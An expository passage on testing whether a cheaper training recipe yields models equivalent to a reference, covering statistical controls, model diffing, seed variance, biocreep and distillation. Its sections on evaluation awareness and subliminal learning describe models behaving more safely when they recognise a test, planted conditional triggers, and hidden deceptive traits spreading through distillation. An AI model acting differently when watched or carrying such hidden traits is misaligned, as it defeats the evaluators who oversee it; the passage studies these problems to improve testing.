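The starting model is usually so much worse than the reference that even a crude test can tell them apart. The developer therefore also needs a positive control, a variant of the reference deliberately made worse by about the margin. One way to make it is to insert a factual error into 50 of 1,000 answers that specialists have confirmed as correct, which should lower the score by 5 points. This checks the grading but not the prompts, so the developer should also train a slightly weaker model, for example by leaving out some of the training data, and have specialists measure how much worse it is. The size of the loss has to be established independently of the test, because a test that makes every difference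 look smaller than it is will do the same to this one.

Planted differences can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. The fine-tuning left traces in the models' activations even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces, so a developer who plants a difference by fine-tuning should probably do the same.

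The negative control is a second copy of the reference, which the developer runs and grades exactly like the candidate. The true difference between the copy and the reference is zero, so any clear difference must come from the procedure. The result also shows how much random variation to expect.

These controls don't require a much larger study. If a study has a 90 percent chance of showing that two tied models are equivalent, its margin is 3.29 standard errors. That study also has a 95 percent chance of detecting a planted loss equal to the margin, meaning that the 90 percent interval for the loss excludes zero. If the two checks are independent, even a sound study will fail at least one of them about one time in seven. The developer should decide in advance what counts as passing and what to do after a failure. The EMA likewise wants companies to put their assessment of assay sensitivity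 in the trial protocol.

Here are invented results from three studies of about 2,000 prompts each, with a margin of 3 percentage points. Each number is a model's success rate minus the reference model's, in percentage points, with 90 percent intervals where relevant.

| Model | Expected | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −25 | −24 | −6 | −23 |
| Second copy of the reference | 0 | +0.2 (−1.2 to +1.6) | −0.1 (−1.5 to +1.3) | +2.4 (+1.0 to +3.8) |
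| Variant with a planted 3-point loss | −3 | −2.8 (−4.2 to −1.4) | −0.7 (−2.1 to +0.7) | −0.6 (−2.0 to +0.8) |
| Candidate | unknown | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.9) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.9) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.9) |

The candidate's result is the same in all three studies and would normally count as equivalence, but only Study 1 supports that conclusion. In Study 2, the test shrinks differences to about a quarter of their true size, so the candidate's interval corresponds to a true difference of roughly −8 to +4 points. In Study 3, a second copy of the reference scores 2.4 points higher than the first, perhaps because the developer ran the first copy with a shorter length limit. If the candidate got the same advantage, its true difference is closer to −2.9 points, and the loss might well exceed the margin. The starting model's result in Study 3 looks normal, so that control alone would not have revealed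 the problem.

### Looking for differences that nobody listed

These controls cover only the behaviors that the study measures. Researchers call the search for other differences model diffing.

In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind used a language model, which they call a diffing agent, to look for differences between two models. The agent can send any prompts to the two models and get up to five answers at a time from each, over at most ten turns. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, test any pattern on new prompts, and report a difference only if the pattern holds. They ran 50 searches for each pair of models, each starting from a different everyday request.

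The searches produced nearly 50 findings per pair. Many were trivial, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne". Others would matter for a claim of equivalence, such as one agent's report that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor refused.

The Google DeepMind team also tested the agents on pairs of models where it knew whether the two differed. When the models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. The team then gave one model a hidden conditional instruction, such as to reply in French when the prompt was under 30 words. The agents were generally better at identifying the changed behavior than the condition that triggered it. This matters for equivalence because a developer who knows that the candidate sometimes behaves differently, but not when, cannot tell which users the difference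 will affect.

The agents did worse with a version of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. They found several differences, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, but not the assumption about gender. The differences that the team checked seemed to be real. The team attributes the miss to the test model, because its training had changed more than intended. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but a real recipe will also cause many obvious changes that could distract from a hidden one.

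*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) instead used a fixed set of prompts, 1,000 real requests from the WildChat collection. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences into hypotheses. In the other, a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, showed which features appeared more often in one model's answers. The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the first described behavior ("uses tables"), while the second tended to describe symbols.

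Both methods detected harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial tips, although one hypothesis about this advice applied to only 3.4 percent of the test prompts. Neither method found the gender assumption in the same Gemma model, because the assumption never appeared in the answers to the WildChat prompts. Google DeepMind's agents could have sent the model a question about what to wear to a wedding, which does bring out the assumption, but they had no reason to try it.

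Comparing the models' internals might reveal a change before it appears in any answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder, which learns one set of features to describe the activations of two models at once. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that both models share. Their version therefore sets some features aside for each model alone:

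1. The researchers run both models on the same text and collect 100 million matching pairs of activations.
2. They train the crosscoder to reconstruct the first model's activations from its own features plus the shared ones, and likewise for the second model.
3. A language model describes what each exclusive feature seems to represent, and the researchers pick out the worrying ones.
4. They strengthen or weaken those features in the model and check whether its behavior changes.

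This revealed a feature in Qwen3-8B that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, one in a Llama model for claims of American superiority, and one in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not expected the last one. But most features exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. The results also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American superiority feature in four, and some narrower features in only two or three.

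The method can also struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. A candidate and a reference that share a starting model are similarly closely related, so the method may work least well in the case where a developer of a cheaper recipe most needs it. Comparing two such models directly is easier in one respect, because their activations and token probabilities already correspond. In *Narrow Finetuning*, an agent that could see the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying what a model had been trained on as agents that could only ask questions. *Diff Mining* (2026) found that token probabilities can reveal changes from fine-tuning even on unrelated text.

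### What a search that finds nothing is worth

A search that finds no difference is stronger evidence of equivalence if it was likely to find any difference that existed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the candidate has some important difference that nobody listed, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that probability to 17 percent if the search would detect such a difference 80 percent of the time, but only to 41 percent if it would detect one 30 percent of the time.

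Developers can estimate these chances by planting differences and counting how many the search recovers. Pope and colleagues did this with a method in which one language model proposes a difference and another tries to tell from that description which model wrote new answers. They planted 36 personalities and recovered each one in all four attempts. But a planted personality changed the answers on almost every topic, so this result is only weak evidence that the method would find a difference that appears on one topic in a hundred.

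The choice of prompts can determine whether a study finds a difference. Pope and colleagues also compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about values and personality, testing confirmed none of the 135 proposed differences. With prompts that asked the models to complete sentences, many of them about people, it confirmed about 10 of 50, because the altered model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong. A developer who had used only the prompts about values and personality would have reported that the training had no side effects.

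Rare differences are even harder to detect. If an agent tries one new prompt per turn, 50 searches of 10 turns cover 500 prompts. If those prompts are random, there is about a 95 percent chance that all of them miss a behavior that appears on one prompt in 10,000. An agent that follows up on clues will do better, but a behavior with a narrow trigger may leave no clues. In theory, two models can differ in ways that no feasible test of their outputs would reveal.

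An accurate report would describe the search as well as its result: "Fifty searches found no unlisted difference. The same procedure found 24 of 30 planted differences, each of which affected about 5 percent of prompts." This evidence supports the claim of equivalence, but not for every possible behavior.

### Models that recognize a test

A study can pass every control and still mislead if the models behave differently when they recognize a test. Let $t$ be a model's failure rate under test, $u$ its failure rate in use, and $g=u-t$ the gap between them. For a candidate $C$ and a reference $R$,

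$$u_C-u_R=(t_C-t_R)+(g_C-g_R)$$

The comparison still holds if both models behave better in tests than in use by the same amount, but it can mislead if the new recipe changes that gap. Suppose both models fail on 2 percent of test prompts, but in use the reference fails on 3 percent and the candidate on 8 percent. The test would show no difference, although the true difference is 5 percentage points.

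*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learns about evaluations in training can make it behave more safely, even if it never mentions being tested. A new recipe could plausibly have this effect, for example if its training data contain many prompts that look like tests.

Models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Some of the signal was unrelated to testing, since the models tended to judge conversations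 written by Claude models as more realistic. The scores also don't show whether a model would consider the question unprompted or act on its answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap above 1 percent in how they complied with requests, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its activations. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for covert actions. The problem therefore seems serious for some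 models and some behaviors, and a developer cannot assume that it affects the candidate and the reference equally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

A simple first check is to count how often each model mentions being tested. If the candidate does so in 20 percent of its answers and the reference in 2 percent, equal safety scores are hard to trust. Equal rates are less informative, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

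The developer can also make the tests more realistic. Telling the models that they are in real use isn't enough, because models told this in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) still estimated a 15 to 55 percent chance that they were being tested. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a simulator write several versions of each step, asked a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and kept the most convincing one. A developer comparing two models should get this feedback from both, or the scenarios may convince the reference but not the candidate.

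Real requests make more convincing tests than invented ones because models are less likely to show signs of recognizing a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found such signs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. A developer could have both models answer the same sample of past requests and check whether the difference between the models matches the difference in the ordinary tests.

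If the results disagree, the cause could be the tasks or the software around them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the two by taking tasks that AI Security Institute staff gave a coding assistant and rerunning them in the test software. Real requests are rarely of the most dangerous kind, so this approach works better for common failures than for catastrophic ones.

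Finally, a developer with access to the weights can look inside the models for evidence that they recognize the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open models and found some internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six. The developer could shift both models' activations toward the pattern for real use and repeat the safety test. If the candidate's failures rise from 2 to 8 percent while the reference's rise from 2 to 3, the equal scores probably depended on the candidate recognizing the test. The developer should also shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction, because a shift that large might damage the candidate's refusals whatever its direction.

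## Does the evidence cover one model or the recipe?

Even a study that passes every control compares only two models. It can show that the candidate matches the reference, which is enough for a customer who will use that candidate. But a paper about a cheaper recipe usually implies that the recipe produces matching models in general, and anyone who follows the recipe will train a new model that nobody has tested.

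That model will differ from the one in the paper because training is partly random. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples and the initial values of any added weights, so runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different models, and occasionally very different ones.

### Why more prompts don't help

Suppose a developer trains $k$ models with each recipe and tests all of them on the same $n$ prompts. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true scores between runs of one recipe, and let $v/n$ be the variance that comes from having only $n$ prompts. The standard error of the difference between the recipes' average scores is

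$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{v}{n}}$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points and the developer trains three models per recipe, the first term alone gives a standard error of $1.5\sqrt{2/3}$, or 1.22 points. So few runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, so the 90 percent interval has to extend 2.13 standard errors to each side instead of 1.645. The interval therefore extends 2.6 points to each side, however many prompts the study uses.

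| Runs per recipe | Narrowest possible 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | ±4.4 points |
| 3 | ±2.6 points |
| 5 | ±1.8 points |
| 10 | ±1.2 points |
| 20 | ±0.8 points |

With a margin of 2 points, three runs per recipe could not show equivalence even if the two observed averages were identical. Two recipes with the same true average need about 14 runs each to have a 90 percent chance of passing the equivalence test.

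Many researchers train once per setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is unusually open about this and adds five reruns of one setting in an appendix. Training only once can greatly increase the risk of a false equivalence claim. Suppose the cheaper recipe's models are on average exactly 2 points worse. The recipe should then pass a test with a 2-point margin at most 5 percent of the time. With one run of each recipe, unlimited prompts and the same $\sigma$ of 1.5, it passes 47 percent of the time.

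### How far apart are two runs?

How much models from the same recipe vary depends heavily on the endpoint. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's standard score hardly predicted its score on these images. This happens because many different solutions fit the training data equally well and score about the same on the standard test.

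Language models show the same unevenness. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a spread larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They had already built five more training datasets to fix what looked like a problem with the first. But the model reasoned in Greek in all three runs. They estimate that detecting a 3.2-point difference in accuracy would take about 40 runs per recipe. That estimate is itself uncertain because it uses a standard deviation calculated from only three runs, which was 4.4 points with a 90 percent interval of about 2.5 to 19.

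Two of the Greek runs were fine and one was bad, so an average describes them poorly. For a recipe that usually matches the reference but sometimes fails, the developer needs to report the share of runs that match. If three runs out of three match, the recipe could still fail up to 63 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that at least 90 percent of runs match, the developer would need 29 runs without a failure.

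Safety scores can also vary a lot between seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, five times per setting, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme setting, the model fulfilled 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another, although random variation in the answers accounts for some of that gap. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three recipes and two seeds. Across about 35 comparisons, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers and 8 points for over-refusal.

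Some results vary little from seed to seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained models to describe their own activations and found that DPO improved on SFT by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. It compared the SFT and DPO models within each seed, which canceled out the variation they shared. A developer comparing two recipes can get some of the same benefit by starting both from the same SFT model in each run.

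The most detailed measurements come from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took base models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different collections of text with three pretraining seeds each. They gave every base model the same alignment training (SFT and then DPO) with two further seeds. This produced 150 models, and each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely the rates of failing to refuse agreed from prompt to prompt:

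| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Same attack works best on both |
|---|---|---|
| only the alignment seed | 0.984 | 67% |
| the pretraining run, with the same text | 0.811 | 27% |
| the pretraining run and the text | 0.779 | not reported here |

The first row is mostly reassuring for a developer who keeps the same starting model, because rerunning the alignment training leaves nearly the same weak points. The overall failure rate is less consistent. The alignment seed accounted for 19 percent of the variance in that rate between models, which implies a standard deviation of very roughly 2 percentage points between runs. The models are small, and the main judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern.

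Publishing the seed doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on their own hardware. After alignment, the repeated models agreed with the original only slightly more than models from a different seed did (0.84 against 0.81). Tiny differences in how graphics processors round and order calculations were apparently enough to change the result of training.

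### Several lots of the same drug

Biological medicines are made in living cells, so each manufacturing lot is slightly different. The maker of a biosimilar therefore compares several lots of its product with several lots of the original. Schumi and Wittes mention that vaccine makers also run equivalence trials between lots of the same vaccine, with the immune response as the endpoint.

Comparing a copy of a drug with the original requires several lots of each. If the original's potency varies between 95 and 105 units from lot to lot, a copy at 96 is 9 units below one lot and 1 unit above another. Likewise, a developer who trains ten DPO models and compares them all with a single PPO model can measure how much DPO models vary, but can't tell whether that PPO model is typical.

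For language models, the counterpart of a manufacturing lot is a full training run that repeats every random step. If the recipe includes collecting AI labels or generating training data, each run needs new labels or data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, for the effect they studied, the seed used to generate the training data mattered much more than the seed used in training.

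Ternovtsii and Bilak's equivalence test shows how to check whether a result holds for a training method or only for the models tested. They computed their published intervals by resampling batches of test text, so the intervals cover uncertainty from the text but not from training. However, they also trained each of their five routing methods three times and reported every perplexity. Recalculating the ten comparisons from those runs gives intervals that all stay within 1 point of perplexity, so their conclusion holds for the methods as well as the individual models. Three runs were enough because runs of the same method differed by only about 0.1 points.

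Unlike a drug company, which sells every lot that passes inspection, a developer can train five models and release only the best. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will be, on average, about 1.7 points above the recipe's mean. Choosing a model this way is fine, but reporting its score as the recipe's result is misleading, because someone who trains once will on average score about 1.7 points lower.

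### A new starting model, dataset or size

Repeating the recipe on the same starting model doesn't show how it would work on a different one. Chang and colleagues' table suggests that developers have to search for jailbreaks again after switching to a new pretraining run, even with the same training text and alignment recipe. The effect of pretraining was similar at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and it persisted when the researchers replaced the safety data. Nobody has repeated the experiment on large models, for which a single pretraining run can be very expensive.

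A recipe can also fail outright on a new starting model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO had taught it to rank a refusal above a harmful answer when shown both, but its tendency to comply was so strong that it never began a refusal when generating its own response.

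Changing the dataset can have just as large an effect. In Ivison and colleagues' study, PPO's safety lead came from one of five datasets, so a developer who had tested only the other four might have called the two methods equivalent on safety.

The recipe needs to be tested at several model sizes because the gap between the candidate and the reference may grow with size. Suppose the candidate trails the reference by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters, 1 point at 8 billion and 1.5 points at 64 billion. Each result is within a 2-point margin, but if the trend continues, the gap will reach 2 points at 512 billion.

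To make a claim about starting models in general, the developer has to treat the starting models tested as the sample. Suppose the candidate recipe's score minus the reference recipe's is −0.5, −1.5, +0.2 and −2.2 points on four starting models. Three of those differences are within 2 points, and the average is −1.0. But the 90 percent interval for the average runs from −2.2 to +0.2, which extends beyond the 2-point limit, so the result is inconclusive even if each comparison used 100,000 prompts. The developer can still report which starting models, sizes and datasets the study covered and limit the claim to those.

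When the seed, dataset, settings or starting model changes, the old results help to decide what to retest first. A model trained with a new seed has to be tested before release, but the claim about the recipe still holds if it was already based on enough runs. If the dataset or settings change, new runs of the recipe have to be tested on every endpoint that the change could plausibly affect. If the starting model changes, very little of the old evidence still applies, and both the cheaper recipe and the reference recipe have to be rerun on the new starting model.

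### Small losses that add up

A developer who replaces models regularly faces another problem even if every comparison is sound. Suppose the original reference answers 90 percent of prompts acceptably. Each new generation has to be no more than 2 points worse than the last, and each loses the full 2 points:

$$90 \to 88 \to 86 \to 84 \to 82 \to 80$$

After five generations, users get twice as many bad answers as before. If the starting model scored 75, alignment training now adds 5 points instead of 15. A margin that preserves a fraction of the effect has the same weakness, since keeping 90 percent of the effect in each of five generations leaves 59 percent.

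This accumulation of small losses is called biocreep, and the example is close to the worst case. A model that is truly 2 points worse passes a test with a 2-point margin at most 5 percent of the time, so five such losses in a row are very unlikely unless the developer tries many candidates per generation. Losses of 1 point are more realistic. In a large enough study, a model that is 1 point worse will pass nearly every time, as it should, but five such losses add up to 5 points.

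Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this happens with drugs. Each simulated history began with a drug that had beaten a placebo. Ten trials of new drugs followed, and each new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted the histories in which an almost useless drug won approval.

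As long as each drug worked equally well in every trial, useless drugs passed in at most 6 percent of histories, and in most scenarios in fewer than 1 percent. When the share of patients who could benefit from such drugs fell steadily from trial to trial, the figure rose to as much as 16 percent, and larger trials helped less. In one scenario the new drugs were also slightly worse, on average, than the standard at the time, and the figure was 23 percent. Overestimating the first drug's effect made useless drugs more likely to pass later, because every later estimate built on it.

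Cheaper recipes resemble the unfavorable scenarios because developers design them to imitate the current model at a lower price, so we should expect the resulting models to be slightly worse. A developer may also adopt a cheaper model that scores a little lower than the current one, whereas in most of the simulations a new drug became the standard only if its estimated effect was higher than the old drug's.

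The share of approved replacements that are truly worse depends on what developers submit. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and assumed that 69 percent of new treatments are at least slightly worse than the old ones. Under that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56 percent chance of being worse. If only half of new treatments are worse, the average chance is 36 percent. The tests filter out some worse treatments, but not enough to offset a high share of them among those submitted.

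The remedy is to compare each new model with the original reference. With a 2-point margin against the original, even the fifth generation can be at most 2 points worse. A model developer only has to keep the original weights and run them again. Drug researchers often can't make this comparison directly. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids a chain of comparisons by testing all the lengths of a treatment in one trial, instead of shortening it step by step.

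The developer should also compare the candidate with the current model, and require it to pass against both that model and the original. If models have improved from 80 to 88 percent since the original, a candidate at 79 percent matches the original but would still be a serious step back for today's users.

### When the reference changes

Biocreep stayed rare in the simulations as long as a drug worked as well in the new trial as in the old ones. This condition is called the constancy assumption, and it can fail even if the drug stays the same. Schumi and Wittes give the example of infections, where bacteria become resistant, so each new antibiotic may be compared with an older one that now has little effect.

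Jailbreaks have a similar effect on language models. A reference that refused 98 percent of the attacks known at its release might refuse only 80 percent of today's, even though its weights haven't changed. A candidate that also refuses 80 percent matches it, but the developer can't use the 98 percent figure to argue that the candidate is safe.

A model behind an API may also change. Suppose the reference scored 90 percent in January, the provider then updated it without changing its name, and it scores 85 percent in June. A candidate that scores 84 percent in June is 1 point behind the current version but 6 points behind the January version, which established the model's reputation. If an update instead raises the reference to 93 percent after the study, the claim of equivalence is out of date even though the candidate hasn't changed. If the judge is also an API model, an update to it can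 shift the scores of models that haven't changed.

Customers can sometimes detect an update with a test like Gao and colleagues', but it is better not to rely on such a test. The developer should name the exact version of the reference, collect both models' answers in the same period, and include the starting model. The developer should also store the answers so that a new judge can score them later. New prompts need new answers, however, so a reference that the provider has withdrawn can't be used in the next comparison unless its weights are open.

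### Copying the reference

Distilling the reference model aims directly at equivalence, but it complicates the claim about the recipe. The recipe needs a finished reference model to copy, so it can't replace the expensive recipe that produced that model, and its cost for a new starting model includes training a new reference. The runs are also no longer independent, because all students of one teacher copy the same reference run. Ten such students show only how much students of that teacher vary. To learn whether the recipe works in general, the developer needs several teachers, each with its own students.

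A student model can pick up more than the content of its teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior could spread the same way, through data that looked harmless. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. Nature published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

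A simplified calculation shows why the shared base model could matter. Let the teacher's weights be the base model's weights plus a small change $\Delta_T$, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The student starts from the same base weights and takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, toward the teacher's outputs. Its weights change by

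$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student and teacher start from different base models, their weights don't correspond and the argument fails.

Real training takes many steps, and the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which the calculation above would not predict. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen student trained with the default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with that prompt and 13 percent without it. Nature Asia notes that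 the mechanism is unclear and that the traits in the original study were simple.

This partly helps a claim of equivalence. If the candidate is a student that shares the reference's base model, it may inherit traits that no endpoint covers, which the developer would otherwise have to check for differences. But it may also inherit faults. If the reference has a hidden tendency to deceive users, the candidate may acquire it even if the developer filters deceptive text out of the training data. The two models would then match, but matching would not make the candidate any safer.

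This fragility is a reason not to count on hidden traits either carrying over or failing to carry over. A developer who trains and tests with the same system prompt may find that the candidate has copied a trait, but the match may disappear when a customer writes a different prompt. If the developer later distills the same reference into a student with a different base model, the hidden traits may not carry over at all. Each trait that matters, good or bad, still needs its own endpoint, tested under the system prompts that customers will use.
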